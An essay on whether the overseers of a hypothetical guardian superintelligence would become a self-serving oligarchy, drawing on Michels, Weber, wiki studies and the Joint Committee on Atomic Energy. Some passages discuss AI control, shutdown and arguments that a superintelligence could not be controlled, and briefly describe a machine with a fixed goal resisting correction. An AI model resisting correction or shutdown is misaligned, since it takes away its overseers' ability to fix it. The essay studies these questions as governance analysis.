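# The iron law of oligarchy and the overseers of a guardian superintelligence

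## What a guardian superintelligence is and why its overseers are a worry

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than people and aligned with human instructions or values, designed to prevent other catastrophes. Some writers on human survival have proposed building one to protect everyone from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and rival AI. In many versions, a small group of overseers, the oversight body, would have authority to instruct it, correct it or shut it down. Neither the system nor such a body exists, but scholars of politics have long studied small groups that hold great power and pick their own members. Their findings give some reason to ask whom the overseers would be serving after thirty or a hundred years.

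### Superintelligence and alignment

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined a superintelligence as any intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the chess computer, doesn't qualify because it excels at only one game. Neither do corporations or the scientific community, because they lack the integration of a single mind and do many things worse than one person does. AI 2027, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, similarly defines a superintelligence as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

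A system is aligned if its goals match what people want from it. A legal study, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), distinguishes the alignment problem from the control problem, which is whether people could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are.

Builders could align a system with "what people want" in two ways. They could align it with instructions, so that it does what authorized people tell it, which gives its power to whoever issues the instructions. Or they could align it with values, so that it acts on a lasting idea of what is good for people, which gives much of that power to whoever wrote the values down at the start.

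### The proposal and where it came from

The guardian idea appears in the same 2003 paper. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other threats to human survival, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of warring states or terrorists. If people build superintelligence first, he argued, it can protect them from nanotechnology later, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they must survive it unaided and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. Since he expected someone to build superintelligence eventually, he concluded that building it soon, and with great care, seemed to minimize the total risk. That conclusion depends heavily on the first superintelligence turning out well. The paper also gives an example of one turning out badly, in which a machine converts the Earth into paperclip factories because its programmers made a mistake in setting its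 goal.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer to a specification. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its preset goals would be to help abolish disease and scarcity, to stop technologies that threatened its work, and to avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

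His case has five premises. First, halting technological progress is impractical. Second, as technology advances, people need less money and skill to do great damage. Third, people also become less able to monitor new technology and prevent disasters. Fourth, a nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably deliver a good future in one leap. Fifth, permanently restraining technology would be undesirable, so the nanny must be temporary.

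The claim about ease of building is the most open to challenge of these. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems that a fully friendly superintelligence poses. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger form of this objection. He thought that keeping a machine's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent is a deep philosophical problem, but that the nanny avoids it because its builders forbid it to rewrite itself in that way.

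A single guardian superintelligence would have to protect against quite different dangers. A small team with a modest laboratory might start an engineered pandemic, so the guardian would have to watch individuals and intervene before they released a pathogen. To prevent nuclear war, it would have to restrain governments, and Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could probably develop weapons to safely disarm a nuclear power. It would also have to stop anyone from building a stronger AI with other aims. Each of these tasks would require more power than any government has held.

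Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart it. Its appeal for Bostrom was coordination, since it could end arms races that many independent powers cannot end among themselves. He also cautioned that it need not be a vast, meddling bureaucracy, because a machine might work almost invisibly, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people to their own affairs.

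He acknowledged that a bad singleton would lack the correctives that exist today when a single state goes bad. Competitors overtake such a state, other states may invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and flourishing neighbours give its reformers a model. He added that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable.

### Why people would stay in command

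Goertzel's nanny and Bostrom's friendly machine both follow goals fixed at the start, with no committee over them. Those goals may be wrong, and Bostrom's own reasoning shows why they would be hard to correct. A machine with a definite top goal has no reason to change it, since the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved. That stability is good if the goal is sound, but if the goal is slightly off, the machine could pursue it all the way into what Bostrom described as a false utopia, in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Goertzel accepted that nobody can specify the goals with full precision. He proposed making the nanny open to suggestions that it had misread them, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too. The obvious alternative is to give people the power to correct the machine, provided its builders can make it accept correction.

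There is also a political reason. Questions such as how much the guardian should do for nonhuman animals, or which lines of research are too dangerous to allow, mix fact with value, and many people would want them to stay with humans who can hear objections and change course.

More recent scenarios therefore tend to put people in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a case in which the US government takes direct control of developing human-level AI. In one ending of AI 2027, the developers slow down and solve alignment. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast on the scenario, an ad hoc committee of the president, the president's appointees and the company's chief executive remains in control of the systems in that ending.

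The overseers would make three kinds of decisions. They would instruct the guardian on which dangers to act on, how closely to watch people and what to do about a government that refuses to comply. They would correct its goals, or how it interprets them, once something had gone wrong. They could also shut down all or part of it. In AI 2027, officials and developers prepare for this with an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious turns up.

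Some writers doubt that people could control a superintelligence at all. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable because nobody can control what they can neither understand nor predict. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes the similar argument that people who trust in an off switch severely underestimate how hard it would be to notice a threatening superintelligence and turn it off. If these writers are right, the guardian plan fails however trustworthy its overseers are.

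The worry about overseers assumes that the engineers succeed and the machine does what its overseers tell it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that a fixation on controlling AI obscures the question of who controls the controllers, and that oligarchy built on AI may not be much better than an AI catastrophe. Oligarchy here means control by a small, entrenched group that those affected cannot effectively remove. Bostrom described one way this could happen in 2003, when he warned that the creators of a superintelligence might design it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. The argument below concerns founders who mean well, a harder case to recognize than founders with bad motives.

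### The argument in six premises

1. Judging the guardian takes rare expertise.
2. The overseers need to please only a few people in order to keep their positions.
3. They control entry to the oversight body, and they narrow it.
4. They choose successors like themselves.
5. Their interests part from the public's.
6. Nothing outside the body dislodges them.

The argument concludes that the oversight body comes to serve itself. It resembles the iron law of oligarchy, the sociologist Robert Michels' claim that a few leaders come to rule every large organization, but it doesn't need to show that power ends up with a few people, because an oversight body is small from the start.

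The gap in expertise could be very wide. In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of one AI system run at about fifty times human thinking speed, so they do about a year of thinking every week. The company's staff can barely follow, and their relationship to the AI becomes roughly that of a board of directors to a company. If even the staff struggle to keep up, very few outsiders could tell whether the overseers were doing their job well. Those few are also likely to be the overseers' colleagues, and perhaps the only people whose good opinion the overseers need.

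Closure means narrowing who can join a ruling body, by rule or by practice. Requiring every overseer to hold a certain security clearance would be closure by rule. If the overseers could appoint anyone but always appointed people from the same two laboratories, that would be closure by practice, which would be harder to spot. Co-optation means that existing members choose new ones. It makes closure easy but not certain, because members may deliberately look for people who disagree with them.

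The argument depends most on its fifth premise, that the overseers will come to want things that the public does not want, or would refuse them if it could. If they do not, a closed group of like-minded experts could still govern well, and many people accept something close to that from their central bank. Overseers would gain safety, status and early access to whatever the guardian can do, and they would have to weigh those benefits whenever someone proposed to share or end their authority. Goertzel dismissed the fear that his nanny AI would grow corrupt by observing that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology and is not a general law of intelligent systems. That may be a fair defence of the machine, but it does not apply to the people whom other versions of the plan place above it.

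Bostrom's list of missing correctives supports the sixth premise, and so does automation. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its managers had to keep them willing to work. Overseers with an obedient guardian would need almost nobody's cooperation, so a strike or a mutiny would not stop them.

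80,000 Hours also describes a fictional case of how such a body might go wrong. The US government places AI development under a nine-seat Oversight Council. One leading company takes three of the seats and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block that company's merger with a rival, economic models generated for the council forecast collapse, and the proposal fails. Later the company's systems draft most proposals and determine what the other members see. All this happens without a coup or the expulsion of any member. 80,000 Hours stresses that the story is stylized, and it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But it illustrates how three of nine seats might be enough to control the council if the other six members cannot check what they are told.

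The six premises describe tendencies, and the chance that all of them hold can be lower than it seems. If each had a probability of 80 per cent and they were independent, that chance would be about 26 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a body that has narrowed its entry is more likely to choose people who resemble its members, and this raises the figure. Not every premise is necessary either, because overseers might gradually come to serve themselves without choosing successors like themselves. The evidence for each premise comes from parties, city councils, churches, companies and states, none of which had a superhuman adviser, so any inference from them to a guardian's overseers is an analogy.

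Some forecasters would rather avoid this arrangement. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the team behind AI 2027. In it, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, spreads its power widely and keeps the process reversible.

### A council of twelve

Suppose the oversight body is a council of twelve that decides by majority, so a motion needs seven votes and a tie leaves the standing instruction in force. The founding members are able and honest and agree on most things, but they have a lasting seven-to-five split on one question where reasonable people could take either side. Seven want the guardian to keep blocking every new AI that might one day rival it, because a single hostile rival could end the protection everyone depends on. Five want it to license some independent systems under supervision, because otherwise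 nobody will be able to check the guardian or the council.

Now suppose the council fills its own vacancies, and the seven vote together for candidates who share their view. Vacancies alone can then never help the five. If one of the five dies, the split becomes eight to four. If one of the seven dies, the remaining six are still a majority of the eleven, so they can choose a replacement who restores the split to seven to five. To reverse the policy, the five must at first persuade two of the seven, and each death on their own side raises that number by one.

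The seven need not have done anything dishonest. At each vacancy they chose a competent person whose judgement they trusted on the question they think matters most. But the ban they defend also keeps out a rival machine, which is the thing most likely to unseat the council. Because the ban serves both their convictions and their interest in staying in power, an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two motivates them.

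The arithmetic would be different if an outside body picked each replacement at random from a public that divides evenly on the question. If every member is equally likely to be the next to leave, a minority of five against seven has a 7 in 24 chance of gaining a seat at the next vacancy and a 5 in 24 chance of losing one.

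## Michels' iron law of oligarchy and how well it has held up

Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German-born sociologist and protégé of Max Weber, set out his iron law of oligarchy in 1911, in the book published in English as *Political Parties*. He meant it to hold however democratic an organization's founders were. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the first socialist party to reach a million members. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*.

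The SPD seemed an unlikely place to find an oligarchy because it wanted to bring democracy to the German state and claimed to run itself democratically. If a few leaders ruled even there, Michels had some reason to expect the same elsewhere. In 1966 the political scientist Dankwart Rustow dismissed this reasoning as "a brilliantly fallacious argument a fortiori", because other parties need not develop as Europe's social democrats did. One party cannot establish a law, but Michels described the process inside the SPD in enough detail for later researchers to look for it elsewhere.

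### From delegates to a closed caste

The process begins with the organization's size. In extracts reprinted as *Oligarchy* (1970), Michels pointed out that a thousand members can barely meet often enough to settle their affairs, and ten thousand cannot, if only because no speaker could make himself heard. So the members hand the work to delegates.

At first, members control their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could negotiate over wages only with written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn enough bookkeeping to take over the job. Some early English unions filled posts by rotation or by lot. Michels thought such controls could work only on a very small scale. Once a union needs someone who knows the law and can argue in public,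 it stops leaving the choice to chance.

That need creates professional leaders. In the early days of German socialism, the local party representative kept his ordinary job and earned little or nothing from politics. Salaried officials gradually replaced him, and in 1906 the party opened a school in Berlin to train them. Of 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual work. He believed that such schools unintentionally widened the distance between leaders and members.

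The professionals then become hard to replace. Deputies learned about taxation, foreign policy and procedure while the members were earning a living. A party that dismissed them would have to find trained substitutes at once, and would discredit itself by disowning people it had made famous. Leaders knew this and used it. In 1864, when a critic wanted to change the rules of the General Association of German Workers, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to leave unless the association protected him from such friction, and it expelled the critic. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after a dispute with the rank and file over a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three.

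Finally, leaders become almost impossible to remove. Michels observed that a delegate who has held office for some time comes to regard it as his own property, and he wrote that long tenure had begun to turn the leaders into "a closed caste". In several SPD branches, the leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to the party congress. Leaders also claimed a veto over the parliamentary candidates whom local parties wanted to put forward. When they could not suppress a new young socialists' movement, they took charge of it through a central committee on which the party executive, the trade unions and the young socialists had four seats each, so the young socialists could be outvoted eight to four on their own affairs.

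Hugo Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020) lists three resources that keep such leaders in place. They have information that members lack and can use it to win assent. They also control communication. In the SPD, they controlled the party newspapers and could travel at the party's expense to make their case to guaranteed audiences. Finally, they have political skill, because they make speeches, write articles and organize meetings for a living. Advanced AI could change the value of each resource.

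According to Nodia's (2019) restatement of the theory, positions of power also change leaders' mindset and way of life, even when their basic convictions stay the same. Many SPD officials were former workers who now lived more like the lower middle class. They depended on the party for their income, so they put its survival ahead of what the members wanted, and the party turned from a means into an end. Scholars later called this goal displacement, a process that also occurs in state bodies. Michels used it to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, arguing that each needed its national state to exist. According to Drochon, Michels was clear that the leaders ruled with the best intentions, so his theory is relevant to overseers who start out honest.

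### Weber's objections

Weber had been arguing with Michels for years before the book came out. In a letter of August 1908 about the article in which Michels first set out his ideas on oligarchy, Weber (1908) wrote that the "will of the people" was a fiction. He said one might as well let boot buyers, who know where the shoe pinches but never how to make it better, decide how a shoemaker works. He thought Michels had not gone far enough, because no form of democracy, however ingenious, could end the domination of some people by others.

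Michels dedicated the book to Weber, who wrote to him in December 1910 to thank him for an advance copy and filled the letter with criticism. According to Drochon, the letter contains most of the objections that later scholars have made.

Weber denied that power is always conservative. The directors of industrial trusts had revolutionary effects, and so did the Jacobins in the French Revolution. Drochon suggests that Michels could have answered that neither group led a modern mass party. That answer is harder to apply to the Bolsheviks, who took power in 1917, and in the preface to the 1925 second edition Michels argued only that their movement was not democratic.

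Weber also questioned whether the interests of leaders and members clash. Michels believed that workers were revolutionary by nature, so he took the SPD's moderation as proof that its leaders had betrayed them. Drochon cites research suggesting that the members preferred better living conditions to revolution, in which case the leaders were giving them what they wanted.

This seems the most damaging objection because it also casts doubt on other evidence in the book. Michels interpreted the Italian deputies' re-election as submission to leaders who seemed indispensable, but some of those voters may have come to agree with the deputies about the strike. To show that leaders rule, a researcher has to find cases where members disagreed with their leaders and did not get their way.

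Weber's third main objection was that domination runs in both directions. A shoemaker has power over his customer because he knows how to make boots, and the customer has power over him because he pays for them. Party officials likewise know more than the members but need their votes, arguments and dues. Weber thought this relationship could draw workers into ordinary politics, so he welcomed the growth of the SPD's bureaucracy.

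He also suspected that Michels had generalized from the wrong workers, because those in large industrial cities were more defiant. Michels had organized for the party in Marburg, a university town where craftsmen dominated the small membership. Many were printing workers, who deferred to the academics whose books they printed.

### Two palliatives

Michels thought democrats could still act against oligarchy. The English edition of 1915 names two tendencies within democracy that push against it. One is education, which makes people better able to criticize and control their leaders. The other is that parties, each led by a competent few, grow more numerous and complex and check one another. He saw the same competition inside parties, where decentralization prevents "a single gigantic oligarchy" but leaves several smaller ones, each just as powerful in its own sphere.

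Critics have often overlooked this. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political theorist Robert Dahl objected that even if every party is an oligarchy, a system in which parties compete need not be one. Drochon answers that Michels had made much the same point himself. But Michels dropped the explicit list of palliatives from the 1925 edition. By then he had come to support Mussolini and was looking to a charismatic leader instead.

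The earlier edition closes with a fable in which a dying peasant tells his sons that treasure lies buried in the field. They dig everywhere and find nothing, but the digging improves the soil. Michels compared democracy to the treasure, because nobody will ever find it but the search brings benefits. Drochon draws from this a "dynamic" theory of democracy as the continual challenge to whoever rules. On this reading, an organization with entrenched leaders is still partly democratic as long as people have a position from which to challenge them and win concessions.

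### The printers, the union locals and the wikis

The best-known exception to the law also comes from the printing trade. In *Union Democracy* (1956), the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, which they considered the most democratic in the country. They interviewed more than 400 members to find out why. Local unions that valued their autonomy had founded it, so the central leadership had never held all the power. Rival factions contested its elections, each ready to expose the other's misconduct. Members also came from similar backgrounds, which made it easier to decide things together. Lipset and his colleagues still agreed with Michels that every organization has oligarchic tendencies. One union is enough to refute a law without exceptions, but they chose it because it was unusual,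 so it cannot show how often members stay in control. Its factions also show Michels' second palliative working inside a single organization.

Entrenchment can also reverse. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman compared American union locals that had transformed their goals and tactics with locals that had changed little, relying mainly on interviews with organizers. They traced the transformations to a political crisis that brought in new leaders, leaders with activist experience outside the labour movement, and pressure for change from the parent union. None of these depends on sitting leaders choosing to reform. A local with no parent union that drew its leaders only from its own ranks would have fewer ways to change.

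Quantitative evidence comes from wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) uses the complete editing records of 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, from its founding in 2004 to April 2010. Shaw and Hill divided the iron law into two claims: that a small group takes over the positions of authority as an organization grows, and that its interests then diverge from the other members'. They tested the first by measuring whether larger wikis were less likely to add administrators and whether their administrators were more active. They tested the second by counting how often administrators deleted the work of experienced contributors.

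All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, the odds of adding a new administrator fell by 19 per cent. If the logarithm is the natural one, the odds are about 38 per cent lower after a wiki grows tenfold, other things being equal. A 1 per cent rise in the number of accounts went with 3 per cent more administrative contributions by administrators and, after allowing for how much experienced contributors wrote, 5 per cent more deletions of their work.

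The finding about new administrators is strong evidence that entry to power narrowed, even among volunteers with no salaries to protect. The deletions are weaker evidence of diverging interests, because an administrator may delete an experienced editor's work either to protect the wiki or to win a quarrel. The results are also averages, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis looked more democratic than others.

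Studies of Wikipedia itself disagree. Piotr Konieczny (2009) traced the history of its verifiability policy and concluded that the iron law did not affect the policy much. Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo (2016) analysed a decade of data on Wikipedia's norms and found that they had developed in a way consistent with the law.

A more recent study complicates Michels' account of what causes oligarchy. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares the Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia, which are about the same age, share much of their language and culture, and faced similar threats. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, gave it a far-right slant and blocked editors who objected. One of its articles described Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp of the Second World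 War, as a "collection and labor camp". The Serbian edition largely avoided this kind of takeover.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities and proposed that three conditions combined to let the group in. The Croatian edition was an attractive target, its administration was not very open in its early years, and its community preferred informal, personal arrangements to formal ones. Michels thought oligarchy grew out of formal bureaucracy, but in the Croatian case a lack of formal procedure seems to have helped the clique. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely through the efforts of volunteer editors. The editors could appeal to principles that all Wikipedias share, and a small number of people and organizations had responsibility across language editions. Two cases are too few to establish how often such captures happen or end, but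 this one lasted about nine years in a community that anyone could join.

### Oligarchy, tendency and representation

The tests are hard to combine because researchers have not measured the same thing. In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), the sociologist Darcy Leach objected that Michels never defined oligarchy clearly or stated what evidence would count against his law. She found that scholars still disagreed about whether or when it holds after almost a century of debate. She defined oligarchy as a system in which an entrenched minority holds power without legitimacy and usually gets its way even against the majority's wishes. Shaw and Hill's two-part test is one practical answer to her objection, because a growing wiki that kept appointing administrators would have counted against the law.

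Thomas Diefenbach (2019) attacked the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, pointing to worker cooperatives and other organizations without a hierarchy whose members have found ways to keep control. Michels' defenders can reply that he made a weaker claim than his English readers suppose. The famous English sentence is "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but Drochon cites Philip Cook's finding that the German original has "tendency to oligarchy". The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori suggested renaming the iron law a bronze law.

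The weaker claim fits the evidence better but is harder to refute, because a defender can explain any democratic organization by supposing that something restrained the tendency toward oligarchy. The claim is useful only with an account of what restrains that tendency. The printers' factions, the union locals' parent body and the Serbian edition's more formal procedures may have done so.

Another objection is that Michels's conclusion is true by definition. Lipset argued that Michels and like-minded theorists treat any separation between leaders and followers as the negation of democracy, a standard no large organization could meet. The objection has some merit, because Michels took his idea of democracy from Rousseau, who held that a true democracy had never existed. By that standard, every elected parliament is an oligarchy. In *Democracy's Inevitable Elites*, Nodia suggests that the answer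 to Michels probably depends on whether one sees representation as merely an inferior substitute for direct democracy.

But part of the theory survives the objection. Michels also claimed that members can dismiss their leaders only on paper, which is a factual claim. If the test of oligarchy is whether those affected can remove their rulers, a president who can lose the next election is not an oligarch, but a party executive that no congress dares to dismiss may be an oligarchy.

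### A council with no members

The law describes how members lose control of leaders they once chose. The overseers of a guardian superintelligence might never have had members. Their decisions would affect all of humanity, but humanity would not have delegated anything to them unless the founders held some kind of worldwide vote. Without one, the early steps of Michels' process would have no counterpart. Michels' argument about size also gives no reason to expect one overseer to dominate the other eleven, because twelve people can meet in one room and vote on everything.

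The later steps depend on holding office, so they could carry over. Overseers would gain experience that nobody else had, and replacing them quickly would be risky. A threat to resign would carry more weight than Lassalle's if the guardian accepted instructions only from the current overseers. Founders could change some of the mechanism, though. SPD officials put the party first partly because it paid them, so founders could choose overseers who had secure careers to return to. This would probably help less than one might hope, since it became harder to gain power on the volunteer wikis even without salaries.

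The public would lack the leverage over overseers that members have over officials in Weber's bargain. SPD officials needed votes and dues, and Weber's shoemaker needs customers, who can take their money elsewhere. Contributors who dislike a wiki's administrators can stop contributing. Overseers would not depend on the public for money or labour, and if the guardian protected the whole world, nobody could move out of its reach. A world council would also not belong to any larger body, whereas the Croatian editors were part of a larger project with its own rules.

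Education, one of Michels' palliatives for oligarchy, might still produce a public able to judge and criticize the overseers, though it would have no vote or subscription to withhold. Competition between oligarchies, another of his palliatives, would be harder to keep, because part of the guardian's job is to stop anyone from building a rival. Dahl's answer to Michels depends on competition among several parties, and a plan with a single guardian provides only one ruling body unless its founders build competition into that body.

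If governments appointed the overseers, the public would be somewhat like a party's membership, but would choose the overseers only indirectly. Voters would choose legislators, legislators would choose ministers, and ministers would choose overseers. Each step would add another body for the public to persuade before it could remove an overseer. Michels complained that German socialists opposed indirect elections in the state while gradually allowing them in their own party, where he thought they did more harm.

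Weber's letter also offers some hope. He observed that democratic parties often begin with a few intellectuals, and Drochon adds that if a party starts out around a charismatic leader, growth and bureaucracy may bring more people into its decisions, from more varied backgrounds than the first followers. An oversight body would also start with a few founders, so by the same reasoning it could open up over time. But parties took in new people because they needed votes, money and local organizers. A council with an obedient guardian would have little need for any of these, so it would have to admit newcomers for some other reason.

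## Technical expertise as a barrier to outsiders

Even a council that wanted new members would have to find people able to do the job. Judging whether a guardian superintelligence works properly might take knowledge that very few people have, which is the first premise of the argument about overseers. Scarce expertise alone would not make a council self-serving, but it could give the council a legitimate reason to reject almost everyone, and outsiders might be unable to tell if that reason became a pretext.

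Expertise can exclude outsiders in three ways. Too few people may be qualified to serve, though money and training can change that over time. Outsiders may be unable to judge the work, in which case they cannot tell a good overseer from a bad one even if thousands of people could do the job. Or the people already in office may decide what counts as qualified. Suppose a council held that nobody could understand the guardian without having worked on it for five years, and the council also chose who worked on it. The council would then control the number of candidates, and outsiders would tend to attribute any shortage it created to the difficulty of the subject.

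A shortage of experts would not by itself do much to keep outsiders off a council of twelve. If only 600 people in the world were qualified, there would still be fifty for each seat. The shortage would do more to limit outside criticism, because the public would need critics who understand the guardian, do not hope for a seat and are free to speak. If most of the 600 worked for the council or its suppliers, few such people would be left.

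### What officials know and their masters do not

In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society* that appeared in English in 1968, Weber compared the political master of trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought the comparison held whether the master was an absolute monarch, an elected parliament, a people with the right to dismiss officials or an aristocratic council that recruits its own members. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

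Officials then use secrecy to increase their advantage in knowledge. Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond those fields. They resist a parliament's attempts to investigate for itself because a poorly informed parliament is powerless.

The overseers of a guardian would be experts compared with the public but dilettantes compared with the guardian, and perhaps with the engineers who maintained it. They might know enough to hold off their critics without understanding the guardian well enough to control it.

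Weber did not conclude that expertise makes officials the real rulers. He pointed out that slaves had no power even though they were indispensable to economies that ran on their labour. He also thought that a constitutional king often has more influence on his administration than an absolute monarch, because the constitutional king hears some public criticism of his officials, while the absolute monarch learns only what his officials tell him. The experts' advantage therefore depends partly on whether the ruler has other sources of information.

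In 1971 the economist William Niskanen applied a similar idea to budgets. A bureau knows what its services cost and the politicians who fund it do not, so they struggle to tell a necessary budget from an inflated one. Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen built on his work with a model in which politicians know that the bureau may mislead them. Under some plausible conditions, the bureau overstates the costs of its programmes and understates their benefits. The politicians anticipate this and monitor the bureau, which changes its behaviour because it might be caught.

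The less likely overseers are to be caught misreporting the guardian's performance, the larger the penalty needed to deter them. Suppose they gain 1 unit by misreporting, but lose that gain and suffer a penalty if caught. If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must exceed 1 unit to make misreporting a loss on average. At a chance of 10 per cent it must exceed 9 units, and at 1 per cent it must exceed 99. Supervisors who rarely understand what they read would therefore have to threaten very large penalties, and would need the power to impose them.

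### Inspections and complaints

Legislatures have long supervised expert agencies without becoming experts themselves. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of doing this, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, legislators on a police patrol look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, all of which is costly. With fire alarms, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups do the monitoring, and wait for complaints.

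McCubbins argued in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators don't need to master the technical details of policy, only to have enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests. Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints from people affected by an agency's decisions, uses the kind of knowledge that Weber's boot buyers have, who can tell whether a boot pinches without knowing how to make one. Legislators also like this kind of oversight because the complaints concern problems that voters care about, and legislators can claim credit for solving them.

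An alarm works only if people learn what an agency is doing in time to object. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 helps by requiring agencies to announce that they are considering an issue, invite comments, connect their decisions to the evidence and publish how each member voted. Scholars still dispute how well such supervision works. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, observed that some assume experts will systematically mislead legislators, while others assume that extensive oversight is sufficient.

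Alarms would catch some of a guardian's errors much better than others. If the guardian wrongly closed a biologist's laboratory, the biologist could complain. If it overlooked a dangerous laboratory, perhaps nobody would know until a pathogen spread. And if the overseers announced that it had prevented forty attacks, outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether it had prevented any. Only a patrol could find errors of this kind early, and a patrol would need inspectors who understood the guardian.

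### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee

The US Congress faced a version of this problem after the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1946 it created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency of five commissioners, to run the country's nuclear programme. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the commission. In 2004 the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* examined the committee's record.

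Only a small group in Congress oversaw atomic energy from the start because the subject was secret. During the war, the only members who ruled on the bomb project's hidden budgets were the four chairmen of the appropriations and military committees. In 1945, when senators were setting up a temporary committee on atomic energy, Arthur Vandenberg argued that the executive and the military would more readily trust a small group with secrets.

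Congress then gave the Joint Committee sole jurisdiction over nuclear bills and access to restricted data that other committees could not see. From 1954 the committee could also classify information it produced. It had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten. Members could stay indefinitely and did not have to give up any other committee seat to join, so turnover was low. Four of the original 18 members were still serving fifteen years later.

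Stuart Symington had served for 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the military still refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas. He learned how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He had lacked access to this information rather than the technical expertise to understand it. The two are easy to confuse because insiders can seem more expert than others when they have simply read documents that others may not see.

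Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and had no strong interest in it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy usually gave both houses an identical bill, and if they passed different versions, the committee's members negotiated the compromise. According to Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, Congress almost always followed the committee when it was substantially united, even against strong opposition from the administration. The committee negotiated many important questions with the executive, so neither the public nor the rest of Congress got to debate them.

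The overseers also grew close to the people they oversaw. Members of the Joint Committee shared a commitment to developing nuclear power, and in 1960 one of them, Craig Hosmer, complained that the line between the committee's decisions and the commission's was blurred. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, had inside the committee. This happened even though the members did not choose their own successors. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appointed them, and any of them could lose an election.

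The committee was also very effective. Observers have credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile Navy leaders, and with most of the progress in domestic nuclear power. A closed, well-informed group can evidently pursue its mission well, but the public had difficulty finding out whether the mission had drawbacks that the group preferred to overlook.

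Those costs became easier to see as commercial reactors came into operation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *History*), and groups worried about reactor safety objected that the two duties conflicted. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed an act splitting the commission into two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development, which began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

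The Joint Committee lasted slightly longer. In 1974 the House gave another committee a share in overseeing civilian nuclear energy, and by then the Joint Committee's own members disagreed about its future. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the next year, on 5 August according to the Congressional Research Service, though the statute was approved on 20 September (U.S. Congress, 1977).

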